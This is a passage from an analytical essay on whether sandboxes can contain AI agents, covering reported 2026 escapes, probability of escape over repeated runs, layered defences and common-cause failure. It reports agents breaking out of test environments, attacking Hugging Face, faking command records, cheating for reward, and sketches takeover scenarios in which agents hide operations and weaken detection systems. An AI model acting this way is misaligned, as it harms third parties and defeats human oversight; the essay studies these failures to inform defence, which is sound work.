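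These measurements have errors in both directions. AISI timed human experts on just over a third of the tasks and used expert estimates for the rest. It limits how much text a model can process on each task, which makes models comparable but understates what they can do. Even with that limit, Mythos Preview completed the six longest tasks every time, so the test can no longer measure the strongest models well. On the other hand, the tasks are self-contained exercises. AISI also has two larger simulated networks, and a newer version of Mythos Preview completed one in six of ten attempts and the other in three of ten. But those networks are still small and undefended, and the model starts with a foothold inside. AISI says its results don't show how models would do against real, defended systems.

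These figures also don't establish the premise, because it compares two speeds and AISI has measured only one. AISI has no doubling time for the rate at which defenders find and fix flaws. Defenders have the same models and, AISI notes, report significant advances in finding vulnerabilities. After the virtual machine test, according to another comment on Schneier's post, a maintainer of the software linked to a fix for one of the flaws. The feature that contained the flaw was useful only for long-obsolete versions of Windows, and the maintainer thought it should be removed.

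A laboratory has some advantages over an agent trying to escape. It can have its newest model attack the sandbox, with access to the source code, before running anything else there, and each fix protects every later run. But the agent needs only one route out that the laboratory has missed, and if the newest model's motives are in doubt, nobody can be sure that it reported every flaw it found. The second premise therefore looks plausible for large, general-purpose software with many features, but unproven for small barriers that a laboratory builds specifically for containment and keeps up to date.

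### Whether a badly motivated system will try

The third premise is conditional, so examples of well-behaved models do not refute it. The July attack is good evidence that some agents will use considerable skill to get around limits. Cotra compared the agents' interest in the scoring system to that of students who steal an answer key and then look for the surveillance footage to swap it.

Paul Christiano, who helped invent training models on human feedback and now sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board, thinks current training makes such incidents likely. In a series of lectures after the attack, he argued that it produces models that pursue high scores and increasingly cheat, lie and manipulate people to get them. When developers penalise cheating, the models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly. If he is right, developers can't count on models becoming less inclined to cheat as they get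 better at it.

Even so, "will use that skill" is too strong. In Anthropic's replays, Claude Opus 4.7 stopped engaging a real company once the operator explicitly prohibited it, though its hacking ability had not changed. A system with bad motives might also hold back because it expects to lose by trying. Bostrom describes an AI that cares only about receiving secret reward codes from its makers. The first code gives it 99% of all the satisfaction it could ever have, the next gives it 99% of what remains, and so on. Everything after the next code is worth so little to the AI that even a slightly higher risk of losing that code outweighs any gain from a long-term plot. The AI does better to cooperate if misbehaving carries at least a 2% risk of forfeiting the next code and cooperating carries less than a 1% risk.

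The scheme is ingenious but rather fragile. Bostrom points out that the AI might stop trusting the people who hold the codes, or take drastic precautions in case something happened to them. Nobody knows how to give a modern language model such precise preferences, either. The example still shows that a system with the motive and opportunity to escape may not try, because its expectations about the consequences also matter. Good monitoring can therefore deter escapes as well as catch them, at least with systems that think ahead.

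### Useful work needs openings

The fourth premise is true in a weak sense, because nobody has a use for a perfectly isolated AI. But useful AIs can have very different amounts of access to the outside world. Bostrom considers an AI that can only answer yes or no. Twenty such answers can distinguish about a million possibilities, so information gets out, but a person still has to decide what to do with it. An agent with a company's passwords and an internet connection can act by itself thousands of times an hour.

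Commercial pressure is pushing developers towards the larger openings. Anthropic writes that a year earlier it would have rejected outright giving Claude enough access to take down one of the company's internal services. That level of access is now routine because it makes Anthropic's developers more productive. The company believes that better training and safeguards have steadily made failures less likely, while the damage a failure could do keeps growing with access. It also argues that as agents become able to do the work of a person or a team, developers lose more by not using them. This supports the fourth premise better than the purely logical point does. A developer could keep the openings small, but each enlargement brings an immediate benefit, and the added risk is hard to see.

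The same pressure affects safety testing, where isolation might seem easiest. In August 2026, after models from at least three companies had reached real systems during tests, security specialists began to debate whether test sandboxes should have controlled internet access. TNW's *AI firms debate connecting test sandboxes to the internet after breaches* (2026) notes that connecting them would reverse a generation of practice, since researchers isolate sandboxes so that malicious software inside can't do damage outside.

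Dan Lahav, the chief executive of Irregular, argued for internet access because testers need conditions as close as possible to the real threat to measure what a model can do. Irregular has an obvious interest in this argument, because its own misconfigured exercises had let models onto the internet. Federico Charosky, who founded the security firm Quorum Cyber, thought the argument was already over because the models were being tested on the internet whether anyone intended it or not. Gabriel Bernadett-Shapiro of the security company SentinelOne warned that these models may have victims nobody knows about.

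Lahav's argument is reasonable despite the conflict of interest. An isolated model can't look up a technique or fetch a tool, so the test may understate what the same model could do for a criminal with an internet connection. Isolation can also make a test misleading by giving the model reason to think that nothing around it is real. But connected tests put strangers at risk without their consent. When AISI deliberately connected its agents, about 8% of the runs included unsanctioned action against real people or organisations.

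In response, OpenAI is trying to detect problems faster, and aims to alert its safety teams within 30 minutes when one of its most capable unreleased models does something concerning. That would have been quick enough to interrupt the attack on Hugging Face, where agents took most of a day to move from their first success to administrator-level access. It would have helped less with the malicious package that Mythos 5 published, which was online for only about an hour. Testers could also reasonably keep most tests sealed, accepting that the results may somewhat underestimate a model's ability, and connect a model only when a sealed test can't answer the question. The fourth premise would still be true of the connected tests, but it would apply to far fewer runs.

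### Breaches that people can and cannot undo

All of the known breaches in 2026 were recoverable. Hugging Face locked the agents out and replaced credentials, and the registry took down the malicious package. The victims couldn't make copied code or data secret again, but they kept control of their systems and could limit further harm.

The fifth premise concerns an escape from which people cannot recover. Cotra suggests this might begin with a group of agents setting up a hidden operation on an AI company's own computers, then weakening the systems meant to detect it. The company would keep supplying computing power and building better models, which the group could recruit. She thinks the most advanced agents will probably be capable of the first step within six months. The later steps are more speculative, and depend on the company handing over more and more of its work without noticing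 anything wrong.

Christiano defines the end point as a situation in which AI systems make the important decisions and a person who tried to stop them would be as ineffective as someone trying to stop the US military. He thinks there is a high risk of this within three years, and that the odds are roughly even if developers build as quickly and easily as they can. He acknowledges that no quantitative model or set of comparable cases supports any particular number. In his view, the Hugging Face attack followed much the same course as an attempted takeover would, but it differed greatly in that the agents did not see humans as obstacles to overcome and had no ambition to take full control.

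A natural objection is that people can always pull the plug. *Superintelligence 13*, a reading-group guide to the control chapter of Bostrom's book, reports that the science writer Brian Clegg made it in a review of the book, suggesting that someone could shut down the power station if necessary. The July attack gives him some support, because it probably ended mainly when an outside process stopped many of the agents' runs. That happened eight days before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible, and nobody had intended it to stop the attack. Pulling the plug would not have helped against agents that had copied themselves to computers OpenAI didn't control, or against agents that nobody had noticed. Whether a breach is recoverable therefore depends partly on how quickly people discover it and whether they still control the machines involved.

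### What repeated trials add

Even a very good barrier gives a laboratory a large number of chances to be unlucky. Let *p* be the chance that a single run ends in an escape, and *n* the number of runs. If the runs are independent, the chance that none of them ends in an escape is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *n* times. The chance of at least one escape is therefore

*1 − (1 − p)ⁿ*

If the chance of an escape per run, *p*, were 1 in 50,000 (an invented figure), the chance of at least one escape in the 141,006 test runs that Anthropic reviewed would be about 94%, and the average number of escapes would be 2.8. The chance of at least one escape would pass 50% after roughly 34,700 runs. To keep it below 1% over all 141,006 runs, the laboratory would need a *p* of about 1 in 14 million. It could not establish a rate that low by trial alone, because it would need around 42 million runs without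 an escape to be 95% confident.

The formula shows why "1 in 50,000" doesn't mean "won't happen". But it counts escapes of every kind, and the fifth premise is only about irrecoverable ones. Suppose that one escape in 1,000 is irrecoverable. The chance of at least one irrecoverable escape in 141,006 runs is then about 0.3%. With a hundred times as many runs, it rises to about 25%. That is alarming, but only because of the number of runs and the assumed share of escapes that are irrecoverable, a share nobody knows how to estimate.

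Real runs are not independent, which can greatly change the chance of at least one escape. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a laboratory has set up its sandboxes wrongly. If it has, each run has a 1 in 5,000 chance of ending in an escape, and if it hasn't, none of them does. The average chance per run is still 1 in 50,000, but the chance of at least one escape in 141,006 runs is about 10%, rather than the 94% it would be if the runs were independent. If the sandboxes are faulty, however, the laboratory should expect about 28 escapes. A shared weakness makes a clean record more likely but less informative, because the record may only mean that the laboratory was lucky once.

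Anthropic's cases look like this second example, since all six break-ins followed from one misunderstanding about network access. Putting their rate of about one in 23,500 into the formula would wrongly treat the runs as independent.

Runs can also influence one another. Green, quoted by Willison, observes that the notes OpenAI's agents left for each other changed what the recipients did. When later agents build on what earlier ones found, *p* rises as the runs go on, and a calculation with a fixed *p* will underestimate the chance of an escape. But a laboratory that discovers an escape can repair the barrier, which lowers *p*, or stop testing, which limits *n*. Anthropic stopped testing on the day its review began. An escape is nearly certain in the long run only if someone keeps running the agents without improving the barriers fast enough.

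### What does not follow

If all five premises are true and developers keep running a growing number of badly motivated, increasingly capable systems behind barriers, an escape that nobody can undo becomes very likely. The barriers can still be useful in the meantime. In the independent case above, a barrier ten times as strong would reduce the chance of at least one escape in the first 141,006 runs from 94% to about 25%. The chance would return to 94% only after ten times as many runs.

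Most people in this tradition accept as much. Chalmers wanted early AI systems in virtual worlds even though he thought no such world could hold a superintelligence. *Superintelligence 13* compares boxing to slowing down AI research, because both help while people look for a better solution but don't solve the problem. It then raises the possibility that even this is too pessimistic, because a controlled AI might be almost as useful as a trustworthy one, or might at least help people reach a more stable position. An essay on *option control* argues that limiting the options open to superintelligent systems is still important to study, even if some control over their motives turns out to be necessary.

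The failure of containment does not make alignment more likely to succeed, and much of the argument against containment applies to alignment too. Training, like software, can leave undiscovered defects, and a more capable system may be better at hiding them. Chalmers noted that people who create an AI through learning or evolution influence its final values only indirectly, and that good values might not survive as one generation of systems designs the next. The repeated-trials formula also applies. If each new generation of models had a 5% chance of being dangerously misaligned, the chance of at least one such generation in ten would be about 40%, assuming the chances were independent. An advocate of alignment can reply that a well-aligned generation would help to align its successor, so the chance should fall over time. That may be true, but it requires the early generations to be well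 aligned.

Christiano does not believe anyone can yet count on the available fixes for cheating models. Since he doesn't trust the barriers either, he concludes that developers should probably slow down now, which would reduce the number of runs and give both kinds of work more time. Cotra also goes beyond alignment research, demanding rules that bind every laboratory equally. Both accept most of the argument's premises, but neither proposes simply moving money from sandboxes to alignment and continuing at the same speed.

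## The argument that layered containment buys time

A barrier that will eventually fail is still worth building if something useful happens before it does. *Why isn't AI containment the primary AI safety strategy*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that even partial containment buys time, whereas partial alignment could be catastrophic. But "buying time" can mean four different things, and a safeguard may provide one without the others.

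In the most literal sense, containment buys time by delaying escape. A stronger sandbox may hold an agent for a month instead of a day, or until a more capable successor comes along.

Earlier detection gives people longer to respond, even though it doesn't postpone the escape. Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy (2016), in *The AGI Containment Problem*, proposed nesting the layers so that an AI could attack an outer one only after breaking the one inside it. They would put the alarms further out, where the AI would find it harder to notice or disable them. Developers would then be alerted to a breach of the inner layer while the outer layers still held. With a single wall, the first sign of trouble may come when the agent is already outside. Verma (2026), in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, argues that laboratories have neglected this benefit. They moved quickly to lock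 their systems down after the summer's incidents, but their ability to detect a loss of control has not kept pace with what AI can do.

Limiting the damage an agent can do changes what people lose in an escape but doesn't delay the escape. An agent with read-only access to a database may leak the contents but can't wipe them, even if it acts against its owners on the first day.

Containment can also let researchers study a model before they know what it is motivated to do. This use matters most to the dispute about priorities because it makes containment part of alignment work.

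### A safe place to test motives

Developers learn what a model is inclined to do largely by running it, but Babcock and colleagues pointed out that "the tests that would reveal whether testing is safe are not necessarily safe themselves." They imagined a highly capable AI whose only goal is a high score in the video game Super Mario Brothers. Human players have found bugs that let them run their own code inside the game. The AI would find those bugs too, and could use them to set its score to the largest number that fits in the game's memory. If the software that reports the score could represent larger numbers, the AI would also have a reason to break out of the simulated games console and onto the server. It would not need freedom as a goal, or even any knowledge that people exist. Ten years later, OpenAI's agents gained access to other people's computers while working on a hard puzzle,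 for much the same reason.

A test environment therefore has to do more than keep the AI in. Babcock and colleagues wanted logs the AI could not alter, exactly repeatable runs, and a way to restore the hardware afterwards so that nothing carried over. They also wanted to stop simultaneous tests from communicating. OpenAI's tests in July fell short on most of this, as the message board, the leftover keys and the faked command records showed.

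*Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* (2017) explains that the record matters because an unsafe AI would probably have a motive to falsify its tests to appear safe, so researchers need barriers to get reliable results. Isolation alone doesn't make the results reliable. *AI Sandboxes* (2026), a framework for measuring test environments, points out that an experiment can contain every action and still leave a selectively edited record. It asks anyone who claims that a control worked for evidence that the control was active during the run.

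*How do we align an AGI without getting socially engineered*, a 2022 LessWrong post, describes how researchers might study a model in stages. They start with automated tests that return only a percentage, then run experiments that look for specific signs of misalignment. Next they use coarse tools to read the model's goals from its internal workings, and finally finer tools to look for deception. If the model fails at any stage, they retrain it or stop the project. The stages come in this order because anything researchers read from an AI gives it an opportunity to manipulate them. The post concludes that removing a researcher may be safer than adding one if the model is sufficiently capable.

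That advice seems wrong for current models, though it may become good advice later. No publicly known escape in 2026 depended on persuading a researcher, and OpenAI's problem was that its staff read too little of what the agents wrote.

A model may also behave differently if it suspects a test. A commenter on *Timelines are relevant to alignment research* argues that nobody should accept claims about an agent's safety without extensive data from simulations that the agent doesn't recognise as simulations. Claude Mythos 5, by contrast, mistook the real internet for a simulation and attacked it. Researchers who want to know how a model acts when the stakes are real therefore have to know whether it thinks it is in a simulation.

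OpenAI's account of a long-running model gives a good example of how to use this kind of time. Limited use inside the company revealed failures that the existing tests had missed. OpenAI suspended access, turned the failures into new tests, improved the model's training, and added monitoring that followed a whole run instead of single actions before restoring limited access. It published this account on 20 July, the day its responders found Hugging Face credentials among their own agents' files, so the lesson had evidently not reached the team running the cybersecurity tests.

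### Catch, rewind and retrain

*Putting up Bumpers*, a 2025 essay from Anthropic, bases its entire strategy on repeated study and correction. The title refers to the rails that keep a beginner's bowling ball out of the gutter. The essay gives its author's opinions, but it says the approach has already motivated major parts of Anthropic's safety research.

The developer uses existing methods to train a model to be helpful, harmless and honest, and audits it at several points, using many techniques each time. Some audits look inside the model for signs of hidden aims, and others try to provoke bad behaviour. If a warning sign appears, the developer looks for the cause, which might be a badly designed reward or poorly labelled data, then rewinds the training far enough to remove the problem and tries again. Monitoring after release gives the developer further chances to catch what the audits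 missed.

Most of these bumpers test motives, so the proposal isn't a case for stronger sandboxes. It belongs to the argument about time because it relies on people detecting misalignment before it does irreversible harm, on the assumption that nobody will soon understand alignment well enough to get it right at the first attempt. No single method would be reliable enough, but the essay predicts that an early human-level system couldn't evade half a dozen largely independent ones, each built to a high standard. That depends on how independent the methods really are.

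Repeating the loop is risky because it can select for misaligned models that pass the audits as well as for aligned ones. In an invented example, all aligned models pass and 5% of misaligned ones slip through. If half of all training attempts produce an aligned model, about 5% of the models that pass are misaligned. If only one attempt in a hundred does, about 83% are. A developer would need about two attempts on average to get a pass in the first case and about 17 in the second, so a long series of failures is a reason to distrust the model that finally passes. According to the essay, a developer with excellent, varied audits might safely repeat the loop thousands of times, while one with only two or three audits could end up passing a misaligned model within a handful of attempts.

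The essay also describes a limit to its strategy. A system far better than people at reasoning about AI safety might evade the audits in ways no human tester could have anticipated, and existing training methods might no longer be able to align it. The author hopes that by then, well-aligned systems of roughly human ability will be doing much of the safety research.

OpenAI's response to the Hugging Face attack resembles one pass through this loop. OpenAI identified patterns that contributed to the attack and is now training models to stop safely when a task is impossible and to distrust instructions from agents with no authority to give them. But it caught the problem only after its agents had broken into another company. Learning from mistakes is tolerable when the mistakes are small and reversible, and containment is largely what keeps them that way.

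### Capping the damage

In a 2026 description of its product safeguards, Anthropic divided the risk from an agent into how likely a failure is and how much harm a failure could do, which it calls the "blast radius". The blast radius grows whenever agents get more access, so Anthropic's engineers set limits on the environment first and shape the model's behaviour second.

Their experience with human approval helps explain this order. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, originally asked users for permission before it changed a file or ran a command. Users approved about 93% of requests, and the more they saw, the less attention they paid to each. An automated reviewer now stops about 83% of the actions in which Claude oversteps what the user wanted. Training Claude to resist planted instructions works well but not perfectly. On one benchmark, attackers succeeded against Claude Opus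 4.7 in roughly 0.1% of single attempts, but 5–6% of the time when they could adapt and try 100 times.

Limits on the environment don't depend on anyone noticing that something is wrong. In Claude Cowork, the user's passwords stay outside the virtual machine, and the agent gets a temporary pass with fewer permissions, which Anthropic can cancel separately. Users can let it read a folder without changing it, or change files without deleting them. In Anthropic's ordinary chat product, Claude runs code in a container that disappears afterwards. A failure there can do little damage, but Claude can't reach the user's files or keep a lasting workspace.

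Anthropic found that the mature, widely used isolation software in its products held up, while the parts it built itself failed. This counts against the hope that laboratories can stay ahead of their agents by building small barriers of their own. Established software can also fail. Agents repeatedly broke through OpenAI's package service, which was another company's product, though nobody had designed it to hold back a determined attacker.

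Infosecurity Magazine's *The Next AI Safety Challenge Isn't Intelligence, it's Authority* reaches a similar conclusion from the summer's incidents. It argues that because the test environments proved less reliable than their builders expected, organisations should restrict what agents may reach, as they have long done with employees and ordinary software. These restrictions are attractive because they limit the damage from a malicious user, a confused model or an outside attacker. However, they don't delay an escape, and they become less useful each time a company decides that its agents need more access.

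### Whether boxing is easy

*I've updated towards AI boxing being surprisingly easy* makes a much bolder claim than either of Anthropic's texts. It argues that a sandbox could, without reducing an AI's performance, leave it with zero probability of learning anything its makers had not given it. The makers would first choose training data that would be just as likely in a universe with different physics and different inventors. The games a program plays against itself to learn Go meet this condition. The makers would then remove clocks, network connections and sources of randomness, so that nothing about the outside world could leak in. Only random hardware errors would remain, and the AI could not learn anything from pure noise.

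One commenter replied that even a random error might reveal a little about how the computer stores numbers, though not much in practice. More serious objections were that the restrictions would make the AI less useful. An AI needs to know chemistry and mammalian biology to help cure cancer, and it needs to know in detail how existing factories work to design a faster computer chip. Ordinary text contains so many implicit facts about people that filtering them all out would be extremely hard, which seems to rule out language models. Another developer could also build an AI without these restrictions a year later. The post's author conceded that the loss of performance might be a big concern, but still wanted experiments on how much a boxed AI could do.

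The replies are right about usefulness. The argument also addresses only what an AI can learn about the outside, not what it can do to the software around it. The AI playing Super Mario Brothers could find a bug in the game even if it started out knowing nothing about people. At most, the post supports isolating specialised systems that work on abstract problems.

*Here is my read on the history of the AI boxing debate* describes a less ambitious version of the argument. The commenter had suggested training an AI on data that left out humans and computers, selling the games and art it produced, and letting alignment researchers study it in its sandbox. People worried about AI safety replied that this might buy "a little bit of time" but wasn't a very useful plan. Neither side said how much time it would buy or how valuable that time would be.

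### How much time, and what it is worth

Suppose that escaping from a sandbox would take a human expert ten hours, and that a laboratory hardens the sandbox until an escape would take forty. An agent must now manage tasks four times as long, which means that its capability has to double twice. At AISI's more recent doubling time for hacking tasks, 4.7 months, the hardening buys 9.4 months. At its earlier estimate of eight months, it buys 16. In general,

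*time bought = log₂(how many times longer the escape takes) × doubling time*

Because the delay grows with the logarithm of the hours, defenders get diminishing returns. The laboratory must raise the forty hours to 160 to gain another 9.4 months, and to 640 to gain 9.4 more.

The calculation assumes that capability keeps growing at the same rate, that task length is a fair measure of how hard it is to escape, and that the hardening covers every route. An agent takes the easiest way out, so making one route a hundred times harder gains no time if another stays as it was. OpenAI's repairs in early July failed for this reason. Agents that share their discoveries can also divide up a forty-hour task.

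The value of the extra months depends on when alignment research succeeds. In the discussion under *Why isn't AI containment the primary AI safety strategy*, the post's author doubts that comprehensive alignment will arrive before 2030, and argues that even in the worst case containment would buy valuable time to work on it. Suppose adequate alignment will arrive within the next ten years, with every date equally likely. The chance that it arrives in time is then 30% if the barriers hold for three years and 40% if they hold for four. An extra year therefore adds ten percentage points, the 9.4 months add about eight, and the 16 months about 13.

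These gains shrink if success within ten years isn't certain. With an even chance of success, an extra year adds five percentage points. The calculation also assumes the barriers hold perfectly until they fail all at once, which no real barrier does.

More importantly, alignment takes work, and the ten years are ten years of research at the present pace. If the laboratory does no alignment research in the extra year, it will have done three years' work when the barriers fail at the end of the fourth, and its chance of success will still be 30%. If it works at half the present pace, the extra year will raise that chance by five percentage points. The chance could even fall if the laboratory spends the year making its models more capable and therefore harder to align.

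### Trusting the barriers too much

Developers may treat a better barrier as a reason to take more risk. If hardening makes a barrier a quarter as likely to fail, but the developer then runs models that try to cross it five times as often, the expected number of harmful escapes rises by 25%, other things being equal. Anthropic treats some relaxation of oversight as a benefit, because a tight perimeter lets its programming agent run without anyone approving each action. OpenAI went further in July, when other safeguards were off and it relied on a sandbox it had tested.

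The 93% approval rate suggests that people don't supervise agents well without barriers, either. Anthropic's sandbox for Claude Code cut the number of permission requests by 84%, which could improve supervision if users read the remaining requests more carefully. A developer can also refuse to treat one safeguard as a substitute for another. OpenAI now requires monitoring of written reasoning whenever models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools in training or testing. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes monitoring, alignment and containment as safeguards that the company must strengthen together, because the risks of developing and testing models internally grow with the models' capabilities.

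These rules are a reasonable answer to the objection, but they depend on the developer following them. The objection is strongest when a deadline is close and the sandbox has no recorded escapes.

### Learning about strong systems from weak ones

A sandbox that has held a hundred weak models may never have faced a serious escape attempt. If so, its clean record is little evidence that it will hold the next model. The weak models' good behaviour may not carry over either. The 2022 LessWrong post acknowledges that patterns found in less capable systems are not guaranteed to hold in more capable ones. It recommends studying those patterns anyway, because the risk is low, and then checking whether each one holds in a more capable system.

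Developers can test containment harder than a weak model would. Babcock and colleagues suggested putting a human security researcher in the AI's position to see what they could break. *Putting up Bumpers* proposes that researchers who know every safeguard deliberately try to build a misaligned model that gets past them all. If they succeed, the safeguards need work, but failure is only indirect evidence of safety, because the researchers can't try every kind of misaligned model.

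Mathematical proof can avoid the need to extrapolate from weak systems to strong ones. *Containment Verification* (2026) describes a method for proving that the software between a model and its tools will never pass on a forbidden action. The proof covers every request a model could make, so it applies equally to weak and strong models. But it covers only the kinds of action that its designers have modelled, and it does not cover flaws in the underlying operating system or hardware, so the paper also recommends an ordinary sandbox. The proof also cannot correct a bad decision about what to permit. Claude Cowork, for example, sent a user's files to a stranger through a connection that Anthropic had approved.

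None of these replies applies to superintelligence except the proof, and that only within narrow limits. But the argument that containment buys time may require only that the barriers contain the next few generations of models while people learn from those models. A developer therefore has to gather new evidence for each generation that the barriers hold.

### Competition and the cost of isolation

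Babcock and colleagues sorted containment by how much it burdens developers. Light measures are about as burdensome as adopting a piece of software, medium ones noticeably slow the work, and heavy ones severely limit what the AI can do. An AI allowed to answer only a few multiple-choice questions would have trouble talking its way out, but few people would pay for it. Babcock and colleagues thought developers were unlikely to adopt more than light containment for the AI of 2016, and that light containment would probably be too weak for an AI that could improve itself.

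Competition makes the heavier measures hard to sustain. The New Indian Express' *Why India must have a plan to play with AI fire* argues that a laboratory looks imprudent to its investors if it isn't constantly expanding, while pausing seems to give rivals the advantage. It adds that AISI's time for testing models before release has reportedly shrunk from five weeks to five days. If so, developers are leaving outsiders less time to study a model. Companies also loosen restrictions for practical reasons. Anthropic moved the part of Claude Cowork that runs the agent out of its virtual machine because the product stopped working whenever the machine failed to start. The company says this made little difference to security, since the virtual machine still confines the code that the agent runs.

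Containment can also make a product more useful, as it did for the Claude Code users who no longer had to approve every step. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* calls the burden of OpenAI's new monitoring and isolation a "substantial safety overhead", but failures also do serious damage. The July attack led OpenAI to move staff to safety work and delay its research, and SC Media's *AI agents need boundaries they can’t override* reports that Alabama's attorney general opened an investigation and subpoenaed the company. The commentary acknowledges that nobody knows what preventing the incident would have cost.

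A company that thinks ahead therefore has selfish reasons to pay for some containment. But Hugging Face suffered part of the harm from OpenAI's failure, and a company has less reason to prevent harm to others. The writer who wanted containment to be the primary strategy concluded that it would need regulation, as nuclear power does. Without regulation, companies will probably keep the light measures that make their products easier to sell. They are more likely to give up the heavy ones, such as isolating a finished model for months while researchers investigate its motivations.

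## Why layers of defence fail together

A company that won't pay for one very strong barrier may hope that several modest ones will do the same job. Engineers call this defence in depth, which means using several layers of protection so that no single failure leads to harm. The term comes from warfare, where an army spreads its forces over a series of positions so that attackers who break through the first lose time and strength before they reach the next. Nuclear engineers borrowed the idea. In a typical reactor, ceramic fuel traps most of the radioactive material, metal tubes seal in the fuel, a steel vessel holds the tubes, and a concrete building encloses the vessel. The operators also have emergency cooling in case a barrier comes under strain, and evacuation plans in case all of these fail.

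Military and nuclear versions of layered defence are designed for different threats, and the difference matters for AI. Soldiers expect an enemy to look for the weak point, while nuclear engineers worry mostly about accidents and treat failures as chance events in their calculations.

OpenAI and Google DeepMind now also appeal to defence in depth, as Dung and Mai (2025) point out in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*. This approach has partly replaced an older hope that researchers would find one technique reliable enough to solve the alignment problem. Anthropic's bumpers essay relies on the same principle, with half a dozen ways of catching a misaligned model.

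The usual picture of defence in depth is the Swiss cheese model, which the psychologist James Reason developed in the 1990s to explain industrial accidents. Each layer is a slice of cheese with holes, and an accident happens only when holes in all the slices line up. Reason attributed some holes to mistakes by people on the spot and others to older decisions about design, staffing or procedures, whose effects may go unnoticed for years. He also stressed that the holes open, close and move.

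The Swiss cheese model makes it easy to see why several imperfect layers can be better than one. But it doesn't explain what the holes are or how to measure them, and it is much more useful for explaining past accidents than for predicting new ones. It can also mislead, because the slices look independent, so holes that line up look like bad luck. In practice a single decision, such as cutting the maintenance budget, can open a hole in every slice.

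### Multiplying failure rates

Suppose that three layers each fail one time in 100. It is tempting to multiply the three rates and conclude that all of them will fail together one time in a million. This is correct only if the layers are independent, which means that learning that one has failed doesn't change the chance that another has. In general,

*P(A and B fail) = P(A fails) × P(B fails, given that A has failed)*

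If B always fails when A does, the last factor is one, and B adds no protection.

Dung and Mai give an example with ten safety techniques, each of which fails 10% of the time. If the failures are independent, all ten fail at once one time in ten billion. If they are perfectly correlated, all ten fail at once 10% of the time, which makes the combination ten times as likely to fail as a single technique that fails 1% of the time.

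Real layers usually lie somewhere between these extremes, and nuclear risk analysts have needed numbers for them since the 1970s. Their simplest tool is the beta-factor model. Let *n* be the number of layers and *Q* the chance that any one of them fails when someone needs it. The beta factor, *β*, is the share of a layer's failures that come from a cause that disables all the layers at once. Each layer then has a chance *βQ* of failing from the common cause and a chance *(1 − β)Q* of failing for a reason of its own. For the whole system,

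*system failure ≈ ((1 − β)Q)ⁿ + βQ*

The term with the power *n* is the chance that every layer fails separately, and the other term is the chance that the common cause occurs. The formula is approximate because it ignores the small overlap between the two. With *Q* = 0.01, *β* = 0.1 and three layers, the separate failures contribute 0.009 × 0.009 × 0.009, or about seven in ten million, and the common cause contributes one in 1,000. The system therefore fails about one time in 1,000, compared with one time in 1,000,000 if the layers were fully independent.

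| Number of layers | Chance of system failure if independent | Chance of system failure if β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.0001 | 0.001081 |
| 3 | 0.000001 | 0.00100073 |
| 4 | 0.00000001 | 0.00100001 |

With a beta factor of 0.1, the second layer provides nearly all the risk reduction that extra layers can offer. Adding a third reduces the remaining risk by about 7%, and adding a fourth reduces it by less than 0.1%.

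A beta factor of 0.1 is not especially pessimistic. In the NASA conference paper *Common Cause Failures Dominate and Defeat Redundancy*, Jones (2025) says common causes typically account for a tenth of all failures and advises that adding identical units beyond two or three usually helps little. In *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures*, Littlewood (1996) cites hardware data that suggest values between 0.07 and 0.4. He also describes a system that needs two of its three components to work and must fail less than one time in 1,000. Each component could fail about 18 times in 1,000 if failures were independent, but only about five times with realistic common causes.

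The international safety standard IEC 61508 has a checklist of about 40 questions for estimating a particular plant's beta factor, which gives values from 0.5% to 10% depending on the equipment. If beta can be anywhere between the lowest of these figures and the highest of Littlewood's, a system whose layers each fail one time in 100 could fail anywhere from one time in 20,000 to one time in 250, however many layers it has. AI developers don't have comparable failure records, so they know even less about where their systems fall in such a range.

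### Where the model fits

The beta-factor model assumes that all the layers are alike. Rausand's *Common Cause Failures* explains that the model also requires each failure to affect either one item or every item in the group. These assumptions are reasonable for three identical pumps in one room, but less so for a network block, a monitoring model and a set of instructions, where one cause might defeat the block and the monitor without weakening the instructions. The three layers also have different failure rates, so there is no single *Q* to put in the formula.

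When layers differ, an analyst does better to list each shared cause as a separate event. In Rausand's example, two pressure sensors are attached to the same pipe fitting. Either sensor can fail by itself, but both can fail if solids plug the fitting or a technician miscalibrates them. With these events listed separately, the analyst can consider how likely each one is and which equipment it would disable.

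The model can also mislead when people improve individual layers. Littlewood doubts that the beta factor stays constant, because the methods that remove ordinary faults may leave the common ones untouched. Suppose a developer makes each layer in the example above ten times as reliable, so that *Q* falls from 0.01 to 0.001. If *β* is still 0.1, the risk of system failure falls to about one in 10,000. But if the developer has removed only the separate faults, all of the remaining *Q* comes from common faults, so *β* rises to one and the system still fails one time in 1,000.

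Rausand divides a common cause into a root cause, which explains why an item failed, and a coupling factor, which explains why several did. For example, Eastern Air Lines flight 855 lost power in 1983. According to O'Connor, in *The Danger of Common Cause Failure*, all three engines lost their oil because of missing seals. The root cause was a maintenance error, and the coupling factor was that the same error was made on every engine. The crew restarted one engine and landed.

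On 11 March 2011, an earthquake cut off the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan from the electricity grid, and its emergency diesel generators started as they should have. Less than an hour later, a tsunami about 14 metres high hit the plant, whose owner had prepared for waves of less than six metres. The flood left 12 of the 13 generators unable to supply power. Some of the 12 stayed dry, but the water ruined the switchgear that carried their electricity to the reactors. Batteries failed in several units too, and three reactors melted down. The remaining generator, which needed no seawater for cooling, allowed operators to save two other reactors.

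If each generator had an independent one in 100 chance of failing, the chance of losing a given 12 would be one in a trillion trillion. The plant's safety depended instead on the chance of a large tsunami. Varying the equipment or moving it to higher ground isn't enough either, because the generators that stayed dry still depended on switchgear in the path of the water.

### Twenty-seven versions of one program

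Physical separation can protect generators from a flood but not software from a design mistake, because every copy of the software contains the same mistake. An obvious remedy is N-version programming, in which *N* teams write programs from the same specification without talking to one another. The programs run side by side, and the system accepts the majority's answer. This could make the system very reliable if independently written programs also fail independently.

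*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Working from the same specification, 27 students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a simple missile-defence program to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. They were told not to discuss the work. Each program had to pass 200 randomly generated tests to enter the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on one million random inputs and compared their answers with those of a program that had already passed several million tests.

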